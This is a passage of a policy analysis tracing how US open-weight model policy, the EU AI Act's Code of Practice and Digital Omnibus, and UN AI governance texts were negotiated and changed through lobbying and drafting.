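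The negotiators exempted small open projects from paperwork but kept the two duties that benefit rights holders. Supporters of limits got binding rules for the most capable models, defined by a threshold. France, Germany and Italy did not prevent those rules, but the codes they favoured remain as a way to comply with them. Because the bargaining was private, the evidence of who obtained which clause is only moderate.

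The Act does not ban publishing the weights of a model above the threshold. Its preamble acknowledges that developers may find it harder to comply after an open-source release, and stresses the value of notifying the Commission beforehand. Developers must reduce a model's systemic risks throughout its life, but they have few ways to do so once others can remove its safeguards. The legislators left this problem to the Commission's AI Office and the drafters of the Code of Practice.

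### The Action Plan backed open models

The American position moved further towards openness in 2025. Technology companies had disagreed in their replies to the Action Plan request, with IBM and Meta supporting open models and Anthropic supporting export restrictions on certain weights. The White House called for a supportive environment for open models in the plan that July, and left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. It promised researchers and start-ups better access to computing power, and told NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. It also argued that American open models could become global standards, echoing the submissions about competition with China.

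Anthropic did not get restrictions on weights. The Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open model. The Trump administration dropped it in May, and the plan's section on export controls focused on chips and chip-making equipment.

Supporters of limits got some testing. The plan gave the renamed AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the job of evaluating powerful models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and of assessing risks from foreign models. These evaluations resemble the first step of NTIA's procedure, but without its thresholds or the power to act on them. The White House decided to promote open models but did not say what the government would do if an evaluation found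 that a model was too dangerous to publish.

### Where American and European policy stands in late 2026

The White House returned to that omission in 2026. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June letting the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials showed the main AI companies a framework for these examinations. Developers of closed American models would voluntarily submit them for testing if benchmarks showed "state-of-the-art" ability in cybersecurity and cyberattacks. American open-weight models were exempt, at least at first, though the government might review them after a breakthrough in capability.

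Exempting open models from testing while testing closed ones looks backwards if the main concern is that open models cannot be withdrawn after release. NTIA's reasoning partly justifies the exemption, because if closed models are ahead, testing them will show which abilities open models are about to acquire. But this helps only if officials act on the warning, and a review that begins after an open model's breakthrough may come too late to affect its release.

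The public had little chance to argue about this choice. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the details emerged after a White House meeting with top technology companies. Xinhua reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covers. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system, a strong label for a voluntary scheme, though some people in the industry told reporters that releasing a model without the review would be risky.

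Open models also have no special status in the administration's security strategy. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted in August that a White House list of 15 critical technologies omitted them. The omission probably matters little to developers, since inclusion would not have determined whether they could publish their models.

Lawyers and lobbyists still disagree about what should come next. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after weights are public, but only at the right points in the chain. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, arguing that they lower the cost of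 AI across many industries.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. An American company that offers a very capable open-weight model in the EU can therefore skip the White House review but must still answer to the Commission for testing the model, reporting incidents and planning how to reduce systemic risks.

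## How did the EU's Code of Practice settle its disputes?

Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow the Code of Practice to show the Commission that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and the Code's drafters had to work out what that means for an engineer or a company lawyer. They published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025, so outsiders can follow each dispute from one version to the next.

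### How the drafters worked

The Commission's AI Office opened a consultation on 30 July 2024, received 427 submissions, and invited people to help draft the Code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening on 30 September, including model developers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, charities and academics. They joined working groups on four subjects: transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance.

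The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert, and Markus Anderljung, who had commented on NIST's misuse guidelines.

The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) on 14 November 2024. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 submissions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) followed on 19 December, and participants sent 336 submissions by the 15 January deadline. The chairs released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) on 11 March 2025 and took comments until 30 March. They then worked on the final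 text for more than three months without publishing another draft.

The chairs printed their reasons for changes below many of the commitments. In the November draft, for example, developers had to send the AI Office the same safety reports they used for their own decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into a model's risks before staff began it. In the December draft, the chairs removed the requirement and instead asked developers to explain the reasoning behind each release.

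These notes are more useful than anything NTIA or NIST published about the comments they received. But the chairs referred to "some respondents" or "multiple stakeholder groups" without names or numbers, so readers can't tell whether one company or a hundred asked for a change.

### Which risks must developers assess?

The chairs listed the risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk would have to assess. The main argument was over whether harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, belonged on the list.

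| Version | Risks that every such developer must assess | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Illegal discrimination is on the list; developers "may" add risks such as large-scale privacy violations |
| Dec 2024 | The same, with automated AI research placed under loss of human oversight | Illegal discrimination stays on the list, except for deliberate misuse; developers must consider privacy and other rights |
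| March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Discrimination joins the other rights on an optional list |
| July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider rights when they draw up their own list of further risks |

After the November draft, CDT (2024) complained that the chairs had favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harm to fundamental rights. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, proposed seven additions, including job losses, environmental damage and broad effects on fundamental rights. It also wanted small companies to meet the same safety standards as large ones.

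Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, partly agreed with CDT in its *EU AI Act* comments. It feared that work on the listed risks would draw resources from risks better supported by recent evidence. But it also worried about cost, and by March it was arguing that the compulsory list would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

Google and Microsoft wanted a shorter list of mandatory risks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, draws on confidential papers that the two companies sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The chairs made that change in March.

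The chairs weakened the protection of rights mainly in the March draft. The investigators trace the weakening to the December draft, which put most rights in a separate category of "additional risks for consideration". They are only partly right, because that draft also committed developers to considering such risks, whereas the November draft had only allowed developers to add them. Under the March draft, developers had to examine these risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The chairs also stopped requiring developers to define graded levels, including an unacceptable level, for any risk outside the compulsory list. They gave stakeholder feedback as the reason.

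Eight current and former MEPs, some of whom had negotiated the Act, objected in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the final agreement. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

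That argument is strong but incomplete, because the same definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Suppose hundreds of employers use hiring software built on one model, and the model ranks women's applications lower. The harm is widespread and concerns a fundamental right. But if a much weaker model would show the same bias, a developer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chairs also made the change for a practical reason, because they thought companies that build products on a model should be responsible for uses the model's developer can't foresee.

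The practical reason is weaker when the bias is in the model itself. An employer's software supplier can test its own product, but only the developer can retrain the model, and hundreds of suppliers would each have to find the same fault.

In the final text, the chairs kept the four compulsory risks and required developers to compile their own list of other potentially systemic risks, taking fundamental rights into account. Gilbert + Tobin calls this an attempt to split the difference. Campaigners gained a compulsory step that the March draft lacked. The developer still decides whether the biased hiring model poses a systemic risk, but must justify that decision to the AI Office.

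### Who tests the models?

Developers test their own models, but they have a commercial reason to be satisfied with the results. Under the November draft, they would commit to "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or suitable third parties before release. The chairs left "sufficient" and "suitable" undefined and asked when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

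According to the chairs, some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that the field had few mature testing organisations and that the tests could be a needless burden. They also feared that compulsory testing would in effect become an approval system, which the Act does not create for these models. Other respondents insisted on compulsory testing before release. Both sides wanted to know who would qualify as a tester.

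In the December draft, the chairs required a developer to get outside testing for a particular risk if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified tester could rely on its own tests and explain why.

Under these rules, a company whose new model was better at planning cyberattacks than any model on sale in Europe would have to look for outside testers. A company releasing a cheaper model with familiar abilities and the same safeguards probably would not. If the testers concluded that the new model was too dangerous, the company could record its disagreement in its report and release the model anyway, provided it judged the risk acceptable in its own assessment. The chairs stated this explicitly to address fears of an approval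 system.

In the March draft, the chairs reversed the default by requiring developers to obtain outside assessments unless a model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The final Code keeps this requirement but exempts developers whose model is at least as safe as a comparable one, and those who search properly and find no qualified evaluator. Developers who wanted a voluntary commitment therefore did not get one, although the exemptions mean that many releases may never get an outside test.

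The dispute over the list of risks also affects what outside assessors test. In its letter with other civil society groups on the March draft, CDT (2025) pointed out that these assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified. If the developer of the hiring model left discrimination off its list, it would not have to hire anyone to look for it.

Testing after release was less contentious. In December, the chairs proposed a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who test a model in good faith and follow agreed rules. They noted that few respondents had objected to the earlier version. The protection may still be weak in the final text, since the Partnership on AI asks for "robust safe harbor provisions" in future versions in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

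The chairs had more trouble with open-weight models. In November they asked how a developer could monitor a model it had already released. In the March draft they required developers to plan how they would withdraw a dangerous model, but only "if not openly released". A developer that publishes its weights therefore has to do most of its work on systemic risks before release.

### What do developers owe copyright holders?

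The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' right to opt out of data mining. Many websites opt out through robots.txt, a file that marks pages as off limits to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. From the first draft onwards, the chairs required developers' crawlers to follow robots.txt. Most of the argument was about the other duties.

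| Duty | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from other companies | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances, or examine samples where these are insufficient | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No separate measure |
| Pirate sites | Reasonable measures to exclude them | Exclude widely known commercial pirate sites | Exclude sites that European courts or authorities recognise as pirate | Similar to March |
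| Output that copies protected works | Reasonable measures | Best efforts to stop the model from memorising works | Reasonable efforts | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
| Complaints from rights holders | Encouraged | Must accept them, except small companies | All must accept them | All must accept them |

The industry federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Google and Microsoft argued that checks on datasets and lawful access would reverse the burden of proof. Authors replied that they could not prove anything because they could not see what developers had used. The European Writers' Council wanted developers to name every copyrighted work.

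The companies won almost completely on datasets obtained from third parties. The December draft would have required a developer to ask whether the firm that compiled a dataset had lawful access to the works in it, and to check that the answer was plausible. The March draft only required reasonable efforts to find out whether works collected from the web came from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt. The final Code, published in July, dropped the measure. Developers must still obey copyright law, but the Code no longer describes how they should check these datasets.

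The chairs weakened some copyright commitments and strengthened others. Under the March draft, developers still had to prohibit uses that infringe copyright in their terms, except for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory misreads the draft when it writes that the chairs replaced this prohibition with a duty to make reasonable efforts. The chairs had instead weakened the duty on memorised works, which they strengthened again in July. In March they also replaced "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access with a plain promise not to get round paywalls, which is easier to enforce but covers less.

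The chairs introduced the March copyright section as a simpler version that kept the core of the earlier drafts. This description is more accurate for the rules on crawlers than for the rules on datasets.

The chairs did not have full control over the demand for a list of works, because the AI Office wrote a separate template for the public summary of training content that the Act requires. Under the version it issued in July 2025, developers list the main data collections and the most heavily used web domains. A novelist can learn from such a summary that a developer collected material from a particular site, but usually not whether it took a particular novel.

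### Did developers have privileged access?

Developers attended the working groups and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies the separate workshops on the grounds that developers are the main addressees of the Code. The AI Office held the discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it, and promised everyone minutes.

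Drawing on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous, Corporate Europe Observatory reports that other participants never received the minutes. They joined crowded online meetings where they had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones they wanted answered, and they usually couldn't speak or write comments. The AI Office's timeline shows a fourth round of developer workshops in March 2025. Civil society groups got their first workshop of their own that month, after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

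A Commission spokesperson denied any favouritism, telling Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". The Commission's own announcements contradict this by describing the workshops as an addition to the developers' part in the plenary. The better defence is that the chairs needed technical answers from the people who would have to carry out the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

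Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. Developers were outnumbered, but the chairs did not decide by vote, and a small group with regular private meetings can easily have more influence than hundreds of people in an online plenary. Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the Act. The US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

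Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes the more serious allegation that the leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text during the last three months of drafting. If so, they could argue about the final wording on rights and copyright while most participants had seen nothing newer than the March draft.

The investigators also questioned the AI Office's contractors. The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS helped run the process, and insiders said the contractors reviewed or summarised written submissions. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, Intellera's parent company worked with several developers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. An expert on public management told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. According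 to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two campaign groups took their concerns to the European Ombudswoman that June, saying the Commission had not responded.

It is harder to establish whether the access changed the text. The best evidence that it did is the change on discrimination, which the companies had specifically requested before the chairs made it. But the companies also asked for outside testing to be voluntary, and the chairs did not agree. The companies' strongest source of influence may have been their right to refuse to sign. A code that no major developer signed would have been useless, and a civil society representative told the investigators that the aim was to give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

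The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, says the final Code contains most of its recommendations and praises the chairs' efforts to respond to feedback. It does not list the recommendations individually, and its submissions did not cover copyright. In the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in Parliament, said developers had "obtained important concessions", while MEPs had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

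### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code shortly before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft signed after the chairs resolved some of their objections to the December draft.

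Meta refused to sign the Code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Like Meta, DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories, so two of the best-known publishers of open-weight models are outside the Code.

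A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Signatories can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how they comply, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta, which refused to sign, has to persuade the AI Office another way. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) points out that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing is not a complete defence.

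### The Digital Omnibus reopens the Act

On 19 November 2025, four months after the Code appeared, the Commission proposed changes to the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a pair of bills to simplify several digital laws. One dealt mainly with data, privacy and cybersecurity, and the other with AI.

The Commission had held a four-week public call for evidence, which closed on 14 October. Respondents commented on a short outline, and the finished bills came out five weeks after the call closed. The Commission also drew on earlier consultations that year about data, cybersecurity and AI policy, and on meetings with companies. It did not carry out a full impact assessment.

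The bill on AI mostly concerned high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical specifications that companies needed. The Commission proposed to apply the rules once standards or other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn that a company had exempted itself.

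Campaigners saw the package as deregulation. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) calls it an "unprecedented rollback" of rights online. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. Such a comparison can show that companies got what they asked for, but not that they were the cause. The late standards were a reason for delay that did not depend on lobbying, because companies would otherwise have had to meet the duties without the specifications. They do not explain the proposal on registration.

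In a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states accepted the bill's delay but replaced its flexible start with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They kept the duty to register exempted systems. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children. The Code's chairs had asked in their first draft how to treat such images, and in their second had placed them outside the compulsory list of risks.

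The agreement needed a formal vote in both institutions before it could change the Act. It left in place the duties for general-purpose models and the Code. Job applicants unfairly rejected by an AI system would not have the Act's high-risk protections until December 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force.

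## How does the UN get from submissions to an agreed text?

UN negotiators on AI usually look for wording that all 193 member states will accept, so one determined government can often get a clause removed. The EU can pass a law that some of its member states dislike, because the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments decide.

Companies, charities and academics give their input before governments negotiate. They can put a subject on the agenda, propose an institution or supply a phrase that a drafter copies. Governments can then change or delete anything in the text. If a disability rights group gets a sentence on accessible AI into the first draft and a delegation deletes it to shorten the text, the group has no right to object. It has to find another delegation to ask for the sentence back, and that delegation may have higher priorities.

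### How the Advisory Body used its submissions

Secretary-General António Guterres created the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to propose how the world should govern the technology. Its 39 members, chosen from more than 1,800 nominees, published an interim report that December and invited comments on it. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024.

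The UN AI Advisory Body says it received written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held more than 50 consultation sessions and 18 "deep dives" with specialists, and commissioned two surveys, one on the risks of AI and one on its opportunities. Over 2,000 people took part in the consultation sessions and the body's other activities.

The annexes to the UN AI Advisory Body's report give these sources very unequal space. Judging by the contents list, the lists of consultation sessions and deep dives take about a page each, and the survey responses take about 16. No annex covers the written submissions. The members could easily have read 250 submissions, and perhaps they did, but someone who sent one can't tell from the annexes whether anyone agreed with it.

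The members describe the report as a "majority consensus" and write that nobody has to endorse every point, which let people who disagreed put their names to the same document. But the annexes contain no dissenting opinions, so governments could not easily tell which recommendations the members had argued about.

### The agency that the experts did not recommend

The most contested proposal was a new international agency for AI. Its supporters often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an opinion piece on a news site that covers the UN, uses this precedent to argue for international oversight of how companies produce AI. Neither the United States nor China seems willing to open its laboratories, but the United States and the Soviet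 Union looked just as unlikely to agree in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

Nabil (2023), of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, had sent the UN the opposite demand as the Advisory Body was forming. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* called for the UN to update its existing institutions instead of creating an agency. After a draft of the final report leaked, Kerry (2024) argued in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* that the UN should concentrate on widening access to AI and not build a superstructure over the networks that governments had already formed.

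In its interim report, the Advisory Body left open whether to create an international AI agency. It listed functions that international institutions might perform, the most demanding of which included monitoring risks, coordinating emergency responses and enforcing binding norms. In its final report, it discussed an agency in about four pages under the heading "An international AI agency?" and did not recommend one. It wrote that states might need an institution with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

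The Advisory Body proposed lighter arrangements for the time being. A scientific panel would assess the evidence, governments and others would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate the work. The Advisory Body also scaled back the emergency function in its interim report. Governments would instead use the dialogue to tell one another, voluntarily, about incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies.

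Nabil got the main thing he asked for, but his submission may not have been the reason. An agency with inspectors would need the consent of the two countries with the most advanced AI, and the experts could see that neither was offering it.

### Two changes to the Global Digital Compact

Governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact while the Advisory Body was still working. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks. They published a first version, called the zero draft, in April 2024 and revised it several times before world leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September.

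The Compact's zero draft proposed both the scientific panel and the dialogue in April, five months before the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact was still under negotiation three days before that report came out. *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an article from the sustainable development institute IISD, describes the panel and the dialogue as Advisory Body recommendations that the Compact later took up. The Advisory Body's interim report may have influenced the zero draft, and the same UN office supported both processes, so it is hard to say where the proposals originated.

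Two of the changes that governments made to the AI chapter were about scope and money.

| Point | Early drafts, spring 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the chapter | "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity" | "Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity" |
| Money for poorer countries | A global fund for AI | The Secretary-General will develop voluntary financing options, taking account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund |

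The first change removed other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing, from the chapter's title. It also replaced "govern", which could suggest that the UN would do the governing, with a phrase that fits work by any international body. The second change turned a fund into a study of ways to pay for one. Governments that would have had to contribute most had an obvious motive for preferring the study, but the published drafts do not record which delegation asked for each change.

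In July 2024, internet pioneers including Tim Berners-Lee and Vint Cerf complained in an open letter that the process gave people outside government very little opportunity to take part. The drafts were also anonymous, so a group whose sentence had been removed could not easily find out which government to persuade.

### The silence procedure

UN chairs often close a negotiation with the silence procedure. The chair sends every delegation a proposed final draft and sets a deadline, commonly 72 hours. If no state objects in writing by then, the chair treats the text as agreed. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. The two ambassadors put the third revision of the Compact under silence in July 2024, but governments broke it. Negotiations continued until shortly before the September summit.

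Suppose a draft asks every government to publish a list of the AI systems its police use. Of the 193 member states, 150 mildly like the idea, 40 don't mind and three are strongly opposed. The clause would easily win a vote. Under the silence procedure, however, any one of the three can hold up the whole document by objecting, and the 150 have to decide whether the clause is worth the delay. The chair will probably add "where appropriate" or drop the clause. Strong objections therefore count for more than broad support, and states that merely tolerate the text look the same as those that support it, because both stay silent.

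Breaking silence gives a state only a partial veto, because the General Assembly can still vote. When the Assembly met to adopt the Compact, an annex to the wider Pact for the Future, Russia proposed an amendment against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. It then adopted the texts without a vote, which in UN usage counts as consensus. The Assembly could override Russia because few governments joined it and because leaders had already travelled to New York to adopt the Pact. A government has a far better chance of getting its way if it objects quietly, weeks earlier, to a clause that nobody else cares much about.

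### What reached the 2025 resolution

The Compact committed governments to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance but left the rules for both to further talks. The General Assembly settled those rules by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The two bodies closely resemble what the Advisory Body had recommended but lack several parts of its proposal.

| Advisory Body's recommendation, 2024 | What governments agreed by August 2025 |
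|---|---|
| Independent panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | Independent panel of 40 experts with an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Dialogue twice a year, with one meeting mainly on opportunities and the other mainly on risks | Dialogue once a year, for up to two days |
| Voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | Not among the Dialogue's seven listed subjects |
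| Discussion of the panel's reports | Kept |
| Best practices that protect human rights | Kept, as one of the seven subjects |

Incident sharing is the most revealing omission. The Advisory Body had already made it voluntary, and it would have required little from governments. But a country would have found it awkward to tell its rivals about an attack or failure that its agencies could not handle.

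The United Nations website lists the Dialogue's seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to develop and use it
- its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- whether different countries' rules can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

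Some of the wording is ambiguous in a way that helps governments agree. For example, they agreed to discuss transparency and oversight "in a manner that complies with international law". One government can read this as a reference to human rights treaties, and another as a reminder that international law also protects its sovereignty.

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the panel and the Dialogue as "deliberately cautious" and designed to survive competition between the United States and China. That seems right. A month after the resolution, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to control AI centrally. The Assembly was probably able to adopt the resolution without a vote only because neither body can make binding decisions. Chatham House also warned that the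 new mechanisms lacked funding and enforcement powers.

### What people asked of the first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, began six months of consultations in January, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. They also drafted a paper on themes and structure. At a discussion summarised in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing Transregional Partnerships in Challenging Times*, they said member states had received the draft well.

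The UN also asked governments and stakeholders for written submissions, limiting answers to some questions to 300 words. It received about 1,600, according to an automatic transcript of the opening session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The UN published all of them on its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website, so this collection is much easier to check than the Advisory Body's.

One question asked what would make the Dialogue a success. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed "AI red lines", or uses of AI that no country should accept. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted recommendations on prohibited practices and a focus on harms that people already suffer, "rather than hypothetical future risks". The CCIA (2026), the American trade association whose European branch had opposed strict liability in 2020, wanted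 industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

The UN could not grant the CCIA's request in full, because the second Dialogue is supposed to work towards common understandings, which governments will negotiate. It could have discussed the red lines, except for those on military uses of AI, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that military uses fall outside the Dialogue's mandate.

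Stakeholders could apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, and civil society speakers addressed the plenary. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces a timetable with two hours for governments in the opening plenary segment and one for everyone else. Two of the four thematic discussions ran at the same time, so an organisation with only one delegate had to miss one.

In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs but wrote that opportunities to engage directly with governments "remained limited" and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation. They asked the UN to help participants from poorer countries get visas, to confirm speakers' places, and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Participants in a separate meeting, described in Global Network Initiative's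 *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), wanted more openness about how the UN shapes the agenda and uses submissions.

The scientific panel gave stakeholders another way to press their demands, since a government can more easily ignore a campaign group than a panel it helped to create. The panel's 40 members wrote a preliminary report in three months, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The five coalitions promptly cited the panel in support of their own demands on legal liability and disinformation.

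The panel's influence will also depend on how it treats disagreement among scientists. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the record of a February discussion, advises it to make such disagreements explicit and explain the assumptions behind them. Doing so would avoid the problem with the Advisory Body's "majority consensus".

### What the co-chairs recorded

The Geneva meeting produced an 18-page summary rather than a negotiated text. The co-chairs published it on 8 September in their own names. Governments did not have to approve each sentence, so the co-chairs were freer than negotiators to report a demand that some states opposed, or to say who disagreed with whom.

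The summary is organised around four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET). The areas are AI's promise and its wider implications, gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four refers to a government, a group or a disagreement. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, says the summary also identifies remaining gaps. Reporting a gap is gentler than reporting a dispute, because it suggests that governments have not yet reached agreement, rather than that they want different things.

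The civil society coalitions had told the co-chairs in July what the summary should contain, so the two texts can be compared.

| What the coalitions asked for | Closest wording in the four areas |
|---|---|
| A "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and using AI | Opportunities should be weighed against risks |
| Named prohibitions or moratoria, for instance on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |
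| Explicit recognition of AI's environmental footprint | None |
| Capacity in a broad sense, including skills, institutions and human rights expertise | "Capacity, not access alone" |
| Attention to children's rights and vulnerabilities | Protecting children from harm, singled out within human rights |

The environmental demand is the best one to trace through this process. The resolution lists AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical" implications. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU, a bloc of 27 governments, repeated this list in its statement to the Dialogue and added "environmental". The coalitions wanted the same addition. In the first area of convergence, the co-chairs used the resolution's six adjectives in the same order and left out "environmental". Diplomats call such phrases "agreed language" and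 tend to reuse them, because every state has already accepted them and a new word invites objections.

The co-chairs, by contrast, gave child protection a prominent place, although it is not one of the seven subjects in the resolution. The Secretary-General had stressed it in his opening speech, the coalitions raised it, and no government wants to be seen opposing it. New wording can therefore get in when nobody has a reason to resist it. The coalitions may not be the reason it was included, since many others also asked for it.

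The summary does not show that governments differ in how much they emphasize human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compared the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI "grounded in international human rights law". The statements of Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

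The three scholars conclude that a rights-based approach divides governments. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a delegation with a few minutes to speak leaves out many things it supports. Japan, for example, had signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights the year before, and the Group of 77's members had joined the consensus on a resolution that lists human rights as a subject. The statements are better evidence of priorities. Developing countries made clear that they wanted access to the technology and the capacity to govern it, which the scholars consider the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

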